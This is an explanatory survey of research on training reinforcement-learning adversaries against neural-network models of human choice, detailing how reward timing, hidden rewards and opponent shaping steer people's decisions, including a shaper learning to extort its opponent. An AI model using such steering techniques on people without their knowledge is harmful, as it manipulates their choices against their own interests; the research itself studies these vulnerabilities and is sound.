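# Training adversaries to steer human learning using learned models of human choice

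## Learning from reward, and how one agent can shape another's learning

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports an experiment in which people chose between two options a hundred times. Both options carried the same number of rewards, but people chose one of them on 70% of trials because a trained program controlled when the rewards arrived.

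The experiment belongs to a small body of research between psychology and machine learning. Researchers first record how people choose in a simple task, then fit a neural network to the records until it predicts fairly well what a person will do next. This network serves as a *surrogate* for people while a second program, the *adversary*, trains against it. The trained adversary then interacts with real people. Here "adversary" means an agent trained to push somebody's choices toward a goal set by its designer, and that goal may be harmless or even kind. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one of their adversaries to even out the earnings in an investment game. Related work skips the surrogate and uses recordings of past interactions to train agents to influence people or other partners.

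Most of the evidence comes from short laboratory tasks in which people play for cents. The task behind the 70% figure is among the simplest of these, which makes it easier to see how the steering works.

### The two-option task

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) sets out the task for a competition in which researchers submitted schemes for biasing other people's choices. On each of a session's 100 trials, the scheme assigns a reward to the first option, the second, both or neither. The participant then picks one option and learns only whether that option held a reward.

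In Dezfouli and colleagues' version, the options were two squares on a screen and the feedback was a smiley or sad face. Their 157 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and earned $0.40 for taking part plus one cent per smiley face. The competition paid the same rates. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that the competition participants' goal was to collect as many rewards as possible and that they did not know the rewards were split evenly.

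The adversary is meant to make people choose one of the options, called the *target action*. The *bias* is the percentage of trials on which they choose it, so 50% means no effect.

The *reward budget* requires each option to receive exactly 25 rewards over the 100 trials. Without it, the adversary could easily bias people toward the left square by rewarding every choice of it and no choice of the right. Dezfouli and colleagues built the rule into the task itself. An option that has received 25 rewards gets no more, and an option that still needs ten rewards with ten trials left gets one on every remaining trial. The adversary therefore cannot give the target more rewards in total than the other option, and controls only when each option's rewards arrive.

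This still allows about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways of placing the rewards in advance, by Dan and Loewenstein's count, not including schemes that react to what the person does. Some placements are far more useful than others, because participants see feedback only for the option they pick. A reward under the other option uses up budget and teaches them nothing. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe how this becomes self-reinforcing. People who have drifted toward the target rarely try the other option, so its compulsory rewards are easy to hide from them. When they do try it, they often find no reward, which seems to confirm that they were right to avoid it.

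### Q-learning and the softmax rule

How far can timing alone carry a learner? It helps to have one simple enough to work through by hand, and the usual candidate is Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps one number for each option, written Q, which estimates how much reward that option yields. After each choice it receives a reward r (1 for a smiley face, 0 for a sad one) and moves the chosen option's number part of the way toward it:

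Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The prediction error, r − Q, is the difference between the reward the learner received and the reward it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference that a single trial closes. With α = 0.2, a reward (r = 1) moves a value of 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and no reward (r = 0) moves it to 0.4. The value of the unchosen option stays the same.

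*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses the same update for a choice between slot machines and calls it the Rescorla-Wagner rule, its older name in psychology. Full Q-learning has an extra term for the later rewards that a choice makes available. The short form omits this term on the assumption that choices have no later consequences. Q is then just the expected reward of the option, as *Conditioned associations and economic decision biases* notes for a similar task. The assumption is false against a program that watches the choices and reacts to them, and the short-form Q-learner cannot represent these later consequences.

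Values have to become choices somehow. The standard bridge is the softmax rule, which for options A and B gives

P(A) = exp(βQ_A) / (exp(βQ_A) + exp(βQ_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

The two values affect the choice only through the gap between them. The parameter β is called the inverse temperature, though *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* calls it value sensitivity, which is more descriptive. At β = 0, the learner picks either option with equal probability, whatever the values are. As β grows, it picks the higher-valued option more reliably. With a gap of 0.2, the probability of picking that option is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 65%, at β = 3 and about 88% at β = 10.

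In an example that combines the two rules, both values start at 0, α is 0.2 and β is 3. The learner's first three choices of the target are all rewarded, so the target's value rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488. The learner tries the other option once and gets no reward, so that option's value stays at 0. The learner now picks the target about 81% of the time, so a reward placed under the other option has about a four in five chance of going unseen. After only three rewards on the target, the adversary is therefore in a good position to start assigning the 25 rewards it must place under the other option.

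The learner's preference for the target fades without further rewards. Five unrewarded choices of the target lower its value from 0.488 to 0.16 and the chance of choosing it to 62%. A reward received k choices ago (counting only choices of that option) has weight α(1 − α)^k, so at this learning rate a reward from ten choices back counts about a tenth as much as a new one. An adversary that used all its target rewards at the start could not raise the target's value again later. It has to spread them out and assign the other option's rewards to trials when the learner is likely to choose the target.

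Real people's behavior is more complicated than this. Wilson and Collins list several rival models for the same kind of task, including a "choice kernel" that tracks how often a person has recently picked each option, regardless of reward. LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, argue that the update rule, which moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error, may be too simple an account of how people respond to reward.

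*Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) reports the finding that is hardest for Q-learning to explain. In the study, 34 healthy people, 34 with depression and 33 with bipolar disorder pressed one of two buttons to win snacks. People in the first two groups were *less* likely to press a button again right after it had produced a reward. Q-learning cannot produce that pattern at any setting of α and β, because a reward raises an option's value and a higher value makes the option more likely to be chosen. The task differed from the one above (people worked at their own pace, and even the better button gave a reward at most a quarter of the time), so the habit may not carry over. But an adversary built for a learner that repeats rewarded choices would misjudge these people on the trial right after every reward.

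### Networks that carry the past, and agents that plan ahead

With a recurrent neural network, researchers don't have to choose a formula in advance. The network keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarizes everything that has happened so far. On each trial it updates this list using the last action and the last reward, and a softmax step then turns the list into a probability for each option. In the 2019 study, each number was the value of a separate memory unit, called a cell.

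Like the recurrent network, a Q-learner carries a summary forward (two numbers, one per option) and updates it after every trial. Researchers write the Q-learner's update rule by hand, whereas the network's rule depends on weights that they tune until its predictions match what people did. If people tend to switch after a win, the weights can come to reflect that.

The adversary is a reinforcement-learning agent. The *state* is the situation the agent faces, the *action* is what it does there, the *reward* is a number that scores the result, and the *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over the long run, often with later rewards counting slightly less.

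In the two-option task the state includes the person's history so far, the trial number and how much of each budget has gone. There are four possible actions: reward the target, the other option, both or neither. The adversary scores whenever the person chooses the target. (Two kinds of reward are in play here, and they are easy to mix up. The person collects smiley faces. The adversary collects target choices, and smiley faces are its means of getting them.)

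The long run matters because each action also affects later trials. Rewarding the target option now makes the learner more likely to choose it over the next several trials, but leaves one fewer reward for the end of the session. A policy that optimized only the next choice would use too many rewards too early.

### Shaping another learner

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent's environment is fixed. *Opponent shaping*, as defined in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), assumes that the other players are also learning and tries to influence how they learn. The shaper chooses actions partly for their immediate reward and partly for how they will change the other player's next update. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) divides the methods into two families. In the first, the shaper uses the opponent's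 learning rule to calculate how the opponent's parameters are about to change, then takes a step that benefits from that change. These methods require knowing the rule and account for only the near future. In the second, the shaper learns by trial and error how to influence the opponent. In *Leading the Pack* (2023), for example, it plays a run of episodes against a co-player that updates after each one, and updates its own policy only after the whole run. That update therefore credits the shaper's early actions for their effect on how the co-player behaves later.

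*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested the second approach on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Two ordinary learners end up with about −2 each. Against an ordinary learner, the shaper averaged −0.51 and its opponent −2.14, which is worse than the opponent would have done by always defecting. The shaper began by copying the opponent's last move, which rewarded cooperation. Once the opponent was cooperative enough, the shaper alternated between extorting it and defecting outright. It learned this sequence on its own. Garcia Segura and colleagues, who used a small language model for both players, found that shaping led to exploitation in competitive games but improved joint results in cooperative ones.

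Doing the same to people would be hard because training requires so many new learners. Lu and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 simulated runs, each 100 episodes long and starting with a new, randomly initialised opponent, for a total of 409,600 episodes per batch. Researchers can't wipe a participant's memory between runs, so one such batch would require 4,096 people, about 26 times as many as Dezfouli and colleagues tested on the two-option task, and training takes many batches. The shaper in these simple games could also read its opponent's current policy directly, but a program can't look up a person's Q-values, if people have them at all.

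Dezfouli and colleagues call training directly on humans "unfeasible" because of the delays and the number of samples required, and this is hard to dispute for methods that need so much data. The remaining option is to use records of what people have already done. A researcher can train the adversary on the records themselves or use them to fit a surrogate model of people. The surrogate takes very little compute to run, can be reset at any time, and has an internal state that the adversary can read. However, an adversary trained only on a surrogate will also learn to exploit the surrogate's errors.

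## Fitting a recurrent network to human choices

Building a surrogate starts with records of people doing the task without an adversary. For the two-option task, Dezfouli and colleagues used existing data from 484 people. At each point in a record, the surrogate must assign a probability to each choice the person might make next.

### From one trial to a loss

Besides the last action and reward, the network takes in the current observation, which is whatever the task is now showing. The observation matters a great deal in a task where people react to different shapes, but in the two-option task it is always the same two squares. All three inputs update the internal state (the "hidden state") that the softmax step turns into probabilities.

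The researchers then compare the probabilities with what the person actually did. The penalty for a trial is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. Adding up the penalties over all trials and all people gives the loss:

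L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

Here Θ stands for the network's weights, n for the person, t for the trial, a for the action the person took and π for the predicted probability. A network that always predicted 50% would have a loss of 69.3 on a 100-trial session. Fitting the network means computing how the loss changes with each weight, adjusting all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeating.

During fitting, the network always receives the person's real choice as input for the next trial, whether or not it predicted that choice. A wrong prediction on trial 20 therefore does not affect the prediction on trial 21.

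Dezfouli and colleagues built their 2020 surrogates from gated recurrent units. Leaving out some detail, each cell in such a network holds a number h and updates it by the rule

h ← (1 − z)h + zc

where c is a candidate new value and z is a "gate" between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to replace. The Q-learning update has the same form if one rearranges it: Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr. But the Q-learner's α is a constant and its candidate value is simply the reward. In the network, both the gate and the candidate depend on the last action, the last reward and the values in all the other cells. The network can thus represent somebody who learns quickly in some situations and slowly in others, or who cools on an option just after it pays.

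### Choosing the size of the network

This freedom means that a network can start to memorize accidents in the data. A ten-cell network for the two-option task has roughly 400 adjustable weights, while the Q-learner has two parameters. Dezfouli and colleagues guarded against memorization with 10-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, fitted a network to nine of them, scored it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They compared networks of 3, 5, 8 and 10 cells in this way and chose the size and number of training steps that gave the best score on unseen data. (Halting training at that point is called early stopping.) They then trained a final network of that size, for that many steps, on all the data.

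Dezfouli and colleagues fitted recurrent networks to people's choices in three tasks and to the choices of simulated Q-learners. In the go/no-go task, people press a key when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. In the trust task, they decide over ten rounds how much money to hand to a partner. Their supplement lists the settings chosen by cross-validation.

| Data | Learners | Cells | Training steps |
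|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option task, simulated Q-learners | 1,000 | 5 | 46,700 |
| Two-option task, people | 484 | 10 | 1,100 |
| Go/no-go task, people | 770 | 8 | 11,600 |
| Trust task, people | 232 | 3 | 700 |

The trust task provided only about 2,300 choices in total, and its network was the smallest. For people in the two-option task, cross-validation selected the largest network size tested, so a larger network might have predicted their choices even better.

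Dezfouli and colleagues also had a second reason for keeping the number of cells low, which was to limit *extrapolation error*, the surrogate's error in situations that the recorded people seldom or never met. An adversary will push the surrogate into such situations, for example a long stretch in which one option pays in bursts and the other pays nothing. The precaution is sensible, but cross-validation can't show that it worked, because the people in the held-out data had played under the same ordinary conditions as everybody else.

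### Habits that Q-learning leaves out

Much of the case for using a recurrent network instead of Q-learning comes from the 2019 study by Dezfouli and colleagues, in which people pressed buttons for snacks. They compared the network with four simpler models: plain Q-learning, Q-learning with an added tendency to repeat or alternate, a "generalized" Q-learner that tracks several values per button, and a logistic regression on roughly the last 18 trials. They held out one person at a time, fitted each model to the rest of that person's group, and scored its predictions for the held-out person. The network predicted best in all three groups (healthy people, people with depression and people with bipolar disorder). The logistic regression came second, narrowly ahead of the generalized Q-learner.

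To find out what the network had learned, the researchers fed it invented histories and examined its predictions. After a reward, the predicted chance of pressing the same button again dipped, which matches people's puzzling tendency to switch buttons just after a reward. The dip was smaller when that button had already given several rewards. Because the better button had usually given more rewards, this explains how people could tend to switch after a reward and still end up favoring it.

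The other models had more trouble reproducing alternation. People with bipolar disorder tended to follow a short run of presses on one button with an equally short run on the other, and people with depression did so to a lesser degree. Runs of a single press made up about 45% of all runs in the bipolar group, 37% in the depression group and 17% among healthy people. A Q-learner can't represent this habit because its two values track only the rewards from each button, not the length of the last run. Adding a parameter for repeating or alternating doesn't solve this, since it applies equally after long and short runs. Even a generalized Q-learner with ten values per button failed to reproduce the longer back-and-forth patterns.

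Dezfouli and colleagues then gave each group's network the same opening sequence (six presses on the right, then left, right, left) and let it continue by taking whichever action it assigned the highest probability. The networks fitted to the two patient groups kept alternating, but the network fitted to healthy people did not.

Better prediction does not always make a model much more useful. When the researchers used the fitted models to guess which group a person belonged to, the recurrent network was right 52% of the time and the generalized Q-learner 50%. For steering choices, though, the difference between people and Q-learners looks large. In 2020, Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary on a surrogate for people and another on a surrogate for simulated Q-learners, then tested each against the other's surrogate. The adversary trained on the human surrogate achieved a bias of 76.4%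 against that surrogate and 55.2% against the Q-learner surrogate. The adversary trained on the Q-learner surrogate achieved 73.8% against that surrogate and 58.1% against the human one. Both adversaries lost most of their steering effect when switched. All four figures come from simulation, so they don't show whether real people resemble the human surrogate in the respects that made the difference.

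### Smaller networks and readable equations

Since then researchers have asked how small such a network can be. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks of one to four units to individual monkeys, rats and mice in reward-learning tasks. These networks outperformed all of the more than 30 classical models tested with the same number of changing internal variables. In three human tasks with between 918 and 1,961 participants each, larger networks of 5 to 20 units predicted best, although networks of two to four units still outperformed cognitive models of equal size. Dezfouli and colleagues' ten-cell network falls within that 5-to-20 range.

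Ji-An and colleagues fitted a separate network to each individual, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues had fitted one network to everybody. A network trained on one subject alone needed 500 to 3,000 trials before it outperformed the cognitive models, but a person in a typical experiment supplies only 150 to 200. To reduce the number of trials needed, Ji-An and colleagues used *knowledge distillation*, in which a large "teacher" network trains on all subjects together and a tiny "student" network then learns to match the teacher's choice probabilities for one subject. The student needs fewer trials because a probability carries more information than a single left or right choice. For a representative mouse in one task, distillation cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350.

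With so few units, researchers can plot how each reward changes the subject's preference and see the learning rule in the plot. A one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices had a learning rate that varied with the strength of the animal's current preference. Gating makes this variation possible, unlike a fixed α. In people choosing among four options, a reward for one option sometimes lowered the value of the others. Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the gains in prediction as numerically modest. The stronger argument for their method is that the same patterns recurred across individuals.

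People also differ in how they learn. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, distilled two-unit networks for 641 people choosing between slot machines. For some people, evidence that raised the value of one machine lowered the value of the other equally, while for others the two values changed almost independently. A single surrogate fitted to everyone can account for these differences only by inferring from a person's choices so far how that person learns.

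Other researchers search for an equation instead of training a network. LaFollette and colleagues asked people to inspect phones from a factory line and state, after each one, the chance that the next would work. An algorithm then combined candidate terms to find the shortest formula that described how the estimates moved. It found the same form in two experiments (455 and 177 people): the estimate Q changes by ar − bQ², where r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a broken one. With the values from the first experiment, a = 0.11 and b = 0.24, the estimate stops rising at √(a/b), or about 68%, even if every phone works. Above that level, another working phone lowers the estimate, and the participants' answers did fall in such cases. The formula explained about 20% of the variance in the first experiment, against 14% for the standard rule. When it replaced that rule in the models from nine published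 datasets, it fitted better in all but one, a go/no-go dataset.

Language models can run a similar search over computer programs. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* to find programs that outperformed the best existing cognitive models for each of three species on a classic reward-learning task. An adversary designer might well prefer a readable rule to a black box, because a person can check what the rule implies for an untried sequence of rewards. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) challenge a more basic assumption, that the same few running totals both summarize past rewards and drive the next choice.

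### Language models fitted to choices

Each of these models covers only one task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) aimed for a single model that covers any experiment one can describe in words. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices, to produce a model called Centaur. Its loss is again the negative log-probability of people's choices, excluding the instructions and feedback.

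On participants it had not trained on, Centaur averaged a loss of 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for cognitive models built for the individual tasks. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively, for the responses people made. Centaur also predicted choices well on a three-option bandit task, although it had trained only on bandit tasks with two options or more than three. Its loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the cognitive model, which did only slightly better than assigning each option a probability of one third, which gives a loss of about 1.10.

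A larger model may not be the better surrogate for a narrow task. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a smaller language model to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles. Three training methods, including Centaur's, gave mean squared errors between 0.0144 and 0.0155. They cite 0.0113 for an earlier network that was built for gambles and works directly from the payoffs and probabilities, which means a typical error of about 11 percentage points instead of 12.

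Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, scored many language models on data from 208,021 participants. The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant made it worse at predicting people, and the gap has widened in newer models. Describing the participant in the prompt (age, nationality, education and so on) made almost no difference to predictions for individuals. A person's past decisions may help more. Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*, gave a fine-tuned language model each person's earlier decisions about suspected phishing emails, and it mimicked individuals better than a memory model with a fixed formula.

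*Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticizes Centaur for modeling behavior without proposing a mechanism of thought. That counts against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but an adversary could still train on a model with no mechanism if the model responded as people do. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, question whether Centaur responds as people do.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own choices, so that each prediction became part of the history for the next. In one task, one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after trial 50. Centaur had predicted choices in this task better than plain Llama, but it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept picking the old option to the end. Plain Llama switched more convincingly. The benchmark was a simulated Q-learner, which weakens the result as evidence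 about people. But the team also used human data from the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and Centaur on its own failed to reproduce that effect. Binz and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Centaur's scores and exploration on the same task resembled people's. The two teams looked at different statistics, so a model can evidently pass one check and fail another.

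### The next choice and the response to something new

A model can predict a person's choices well but simulate them poorly. Suppose a person picks the left option 50 times and then the right option 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, because it is given the person's real previous choice each time, which corrects it after the switch. When the rule runs on its own previous choices instead, it never switches.

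*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) describes networks that received past choices but not rewards, in a task where rewards had helped to produce those choices. They still predicted choices better than chance, and better than simple summaries such as how often the learner repeats a choice. Such a network would be useless as a surrogate in the two-option task, because the adversary controls only the timing of rewards and the surrogate would behave the same whatever the timing. A good loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has the effect of reward right, even when reward is among its inputs.

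The loss is an average over the recorded histories. An adversary produces its own histories, choosing them based on how the surrogate responds. The fitting procedure does not limit the surrogate's error on histories absent from the recordings. Centaur's results on new tasks partly address this problem because the situations were new, but the model still received each person's real choices up to the moment of prediction.

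A more direct test is to use the model to change behavior and see whether people respond as it predicted. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) propose comparing models of choice by how well they can be used to shape behavior, as an alternative to comparing their likelihoods. Dezfouli and colleagues' 2020 experiment also provides such a test. Against the trained adversary, their surrogate chose the target on 76.4% of trials, and real people chose it on 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that part of this gap may come from differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who faced the adversary.

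## Training an adversary against the fitted model

After fitting the surrogate, Dezfouli and colleagues froze its weights and trained an adversary against it in simulated sessions. If the weights had kept changing during this training, the surrogate would have matched the people it modelled less closely. A frozen surrogate still responds to rewards because its hidden state changes after every trial. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how recurrent networks trained to earn rewards also do all their later learning in the hidden state. A Q-learner works similarly, since α and β stay fixed during a session while its two action values change.

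### The decision problem

On each simulated trial of the two-option task, the adversary receives the surrogate's hidden state, the surrogate's probability of choosing each option, the trial number, and the number of rewards it has assigned to each option so far. For the ten-cell surrogate fitted to people, that makes 15 numbers. The probabilities follow from the hidden state, but Dezfouli and colleagues included them to speed up training.

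The adversary then takes one of its four actions, the surrogate makes its choice and updates its hidden state, and the adversary scores a point if the choice was the target. After 100 trials the session restarts, and only the adversary keeps what it has learned.

The adversary doesn't need the full list of past choices and rewards, because the surrogate's future choices depend on the past only through its hidden state. If two sessions have the same hidden state, trial number and remaining budgets, the same action is best in both, even if their past choices and rewards differ. This is exactly true for the surrogate, but for a real person the hidden state is only an estimate of how the session has affected them so far.

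The adversary assigns rewards before each choice, so it can't withhold the smiley face after someone picks the wrong option. It has to base the rewards only on the probability that the person will pick each option.

Near the end of a session, the reward budget can restrict the adversary's choices. If the adversary has assigned only 15 of the 25 nontarget rewards after 90 of the 100 trials, the task automatically assigns one on each remaining trial, and the adversary can decide only whether to reward the target as well. If the target also has ten rewards left, the adversary has nothing left to decide. Anyone who chooses the nontarget option during those ten trials will receive a reward every time.

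Dezfouli and colleagues did not need a separate penalty for leaving rewards until too late, because the delay already leads to fewer target choices at the end of the session. Training can link the lost choices to the earlier delay because the adversary's inputs include the trial number and the reward counts.

Training is not guaranteed to find the best policy. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a similar problem in general two-player games, where one player knows the other's learning rule and may give up reward now for larger gains later. Against some standard learning rules, it is hard to compute a plan that comes within even a fixed amount per round of the optimum. That result does not cover the two-option task, but a trained adversary could easily have missed a better policy here too. The bias it achieves against a surrogate is therefore a lower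 bound on the largest bias an adversary could achieve against that surrogate.

### Hiding rewards

Suppose first that the adversary scatters its rewards at random. Somebody who chooses the target on 80 of the 100 trials finds about 20 of the target's 25 rewards, and finds about 5 rewards in their 20 choices of the other option. They have seen four times as many rewards on the target, but each option has rewarded about 25% of their choices. A learner that estimates the average reward per choice, as a Q-learner does, would therefore value the two options about equally.

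The adversary does better if it puts the nontarget rewards on trials when the person is unlikely to choose the nontarget. If it places 20 of them on trials where the probability of that choice is 5%, the person receives 20 × 0.05 = 1 of them on average. If the other five are spread over the remaining 80 trials, the probability of a nontarget choice on those trials must average about 24% for the person to make 20 such choices in all, so the person receives about 1.2 of the five. In total, about 2.2 of the 20 nontarget choices are rewarded, or 11%.

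The adversary can place 20 target rewards on the same 20 trials, when the person is 95% likely to choose the target, so the person finds about 19 of them. With five more on ordinary trials, the person finds about 23 rewards in 80 choices, or 29%. Even finding all 25 target rewards would raise this rate only to 31%, whereas the nontarget rate can fall from 25% almost to zero. So in this example the adversary gains much more by hiding nontarget rewards than by making target rewards easy to find.

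Shani-Narkiss and colleagues measured the effect in people who faced their hand-written algorithm. Participants chose the target on about 70% of trials, but the target supplied about 75% of the rewards they found.

Hiding rewards works best on a learner whose choices are sometimes very predictable, because someone who chooses more randomly will find more of the hidden rewards. Under the softmax rule with β = 3, the probability of a nontarget choice falls to 5% only when the target's value is 0.98 higher, which is almost the largest gap possible. With β = 10, a gap of 0.29 is enough.

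### Closed-loop and open-loop adversaries

The adversary in the two-option task is *closed-loop*, meaning that it reacts to what the person has done so far. To replace the simulated hidden state when the participant was a live person, Dezfouli and colleagues ran the surrogate alongside the participant. After each trial, the surrogate receives the person's choice and reward, rather than making a choice of its own, and updates its hidden state. The adversary uses that state to assign the next rewards. It ran on a server that exchanged messages with the participant's web browser.

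During training, the surrogate's choices make up the history, so any extrapolation error carries over into the adversary's policy. Researchers still commonly rely on fitted networks beyond the recorded data. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) uses recurrent networks fitted to human choices to score how humanlike language-model agents' behavior is, including after histories that people rarely or never produced. It checks the networks' accuracy on recorded human histories.

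An *open-loop* adversary acts without seeing the person's choices. Dezfouli and colleagues built one for the go/no-go task, in which the common shape appears on 315 of the 350 trials and the rare one on 35. The adversary decides when the rare shapes appear, and the task enforces the totals in the same way as the reward budget. Its only inputs are the trial number and the number of shapes of each kind it has used, and it outputs the probability that the next shape will be rare. It needs a surrogate only during training, when its score depends on how many mistakes the surrogate makes.

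Dan and Loewenstein used simulations to estimate how much an adversary gains from seeing the learner's choices. The learner was a Q-learner whose rule and parameters they knew. The best schedule they found that fixed every reward in advance produced a bias of 64%, while a neural network that assigned each trial's rewards based on past choices and rewards produced 70%. If the model of the learner is accurate, the best reactive schedule can't be worse than the best fixed one, because a reactive schedule can ignore the choices and follow the fixed one, though training may not find either.

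### Why the researchers used two training methods

For the two-option task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary by deep Q-learning. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the method to train a network to play video games from the screen image. The adversary is thus a kind of Q-learner itself, but its estimates look further ahead than the simple rule for human choice does. A neural network takes in the state and outputs one value for each of the four actions, which estimates the total score still to come if the adversary takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. Training moves the value of the chosen action toward

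r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the point just scored (1 or 0), s′ is the next state, a′ is any action available there, and γ is a discount of at most 1 on later points. The second term is the one that the short form of Q-learning leaves out.

That term can make it worthwhile to save a reward. Suppose that on trial 40 the learner will probably choose the target anyway. If the adversary rewards the target, the network estimates 43 more target choices in the rest of the session. If it withholds the reward, the estimate is 43.5, because one more reward is left for later trials. With one point for the current trial and no discount, the two actions are worth 44 and 44.5, so the adversary withholds the reward.

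The adversary usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but occasionally picks one at random in case that action's estimate is too low. It stores its recent experience, up to 400,000 trials in Dezfouli and colleagues' final settings, and trains on random samples from that store, so each simulated trial can contribute to many updates.

Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings and tested each at nine points during training, which gave 162 candidate adversaries for each kind of learner. They ran every candidate through 2,000 simulated sessions and kept the one with the highest average bias. This selection step alone took 324,000 sessions for each kind of learner, which would have cost about $130,000 before bonuses with real participants at $0.40 each. The procedure also favors whichever candidate best exploits the surrogate, including any errors in how it models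 people.

The go/no-go task is three and a half times as long, and Dezfouli and colleagues say they switched to advantage actor-critic for that reason. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) explains that in basic Q-learning, a point directly changes only the value of the action just before it. Later updates carry the effect back to earlier actions one step at a time. If a rare shape on trial 50 makes a mistake on trial 200 more likely, Q-learning could therefore need a great many updates to learn the connection.

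Actor-critic methods train two networks. The "actor" outputs a probability for each action, and the "critic" estimates the score still to come from the current state. The *advantage* is the total of the points that follow an action minus the critic's estimate. When it is positive, training makes that action more likely in similar situations. In Mnih and colleagues' version, the calculation uses points from several trials at once, so those points influence earlier actions faster. Dezfouli and colleagues added a small bonus for varied choices, which makes the actor less likely to settle too early on a poor routine. Because the trained actor still outputs probabilities, different participants can see the rare shapes at different times.

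For the trust task, which lasts only ten rounds, Dezfouli and colleagues went back to deep Q-learning. The person invests money, the experimenter triples it, and the adversary returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the result. Unlike in the two-option task, the adversary sees the person's latest choice before it acts. They trained two adversaries that differed only in how they scored. One earned the money it kept in each round. The other scored nothing until the last round, when it lost points equal to the gap between the two players' total earnings. The second adversary had to learn from a single number at the end of the game, which is easier over ten rounds than over 350.

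### A test on simulated Q-learners

Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the procedure on learners whose learning rule they knew. They simulated 1,000 Q-learners with the parameters Dan and Loewenstein had used, fitted a surrogate to their choices, and trained an adversary against the surrogate. Neither network contained the Q-learning formula. The adversary achieved a bias of 73.8% against the surrogate and 73.4% against an actual Q-learner.

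A loss of only 0.4 points means the surrogate had captured nearly everything about Q-learning that the adversary exploited. The test was favorable because the data came from a thousand learners following one simple rule. When the researchers moved from the human surrogate to real people, the loss was more than six points.

The adversary also did slightly better than Dan and Loewenstein's reactive network, which reached 70% even though its designers knew the rule. Knowing the rule can't lower the best achievable bias, so their network probably hadn't found the best policy.

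Two simulated sessions illustrate the adversary's tactic. In the first half, it assigned only a few rewards to the target and none to the other option. Those few rewards kept the probability of choosing the target at around 70 to 80%, because the other option never gave a reward. Toward the end, the adversary used up the nontarget rewards on trials when the learner was more likely to choose the target. It also rewarded the target more often then, to offset the nontarget rewards that the learner did receive.

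Much of the benefit seems to come from delaying the nontarget rewards. If the probability of a nontarget choice were 25% on every trial, the learner would find about six of the 25 nontarget rewards no matter when they fell. Placing the rewards late would keep those six out of the first half, so they would influence fewer trials.

Delaying the nontarget rewards is not enough on its own. Dan and Loewenstein tested a simple schedule, based on the idea that first impressions matter, that put all the target rewards at the start and all the nontarget rewards at the end. It produced a bias of only 55% in their simulated Q-learner. In the last 25 trials, this schedule has no target rewards left, while the other option gives a reward on every trial. The trained adversary left enough target rewards for those trials to compete with the other option's rewards.

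### Switching the opponents

The adversary trained on the human surrogate found different tactics. In simulation, both adversaries lost most of their effect when each faced the other's surrogate.

| Adversary trained on | Tested on Q-learner surrogate | Tested on human surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner surrogate | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Human surrogate | 55.2% | 76.4% |

The lowest figure, 55.2%, is close to what Dan and Loewenstein's first-impressions schedule achieved against a Q-learner. That schedule requires no training and doesn't react to the learner's choices.

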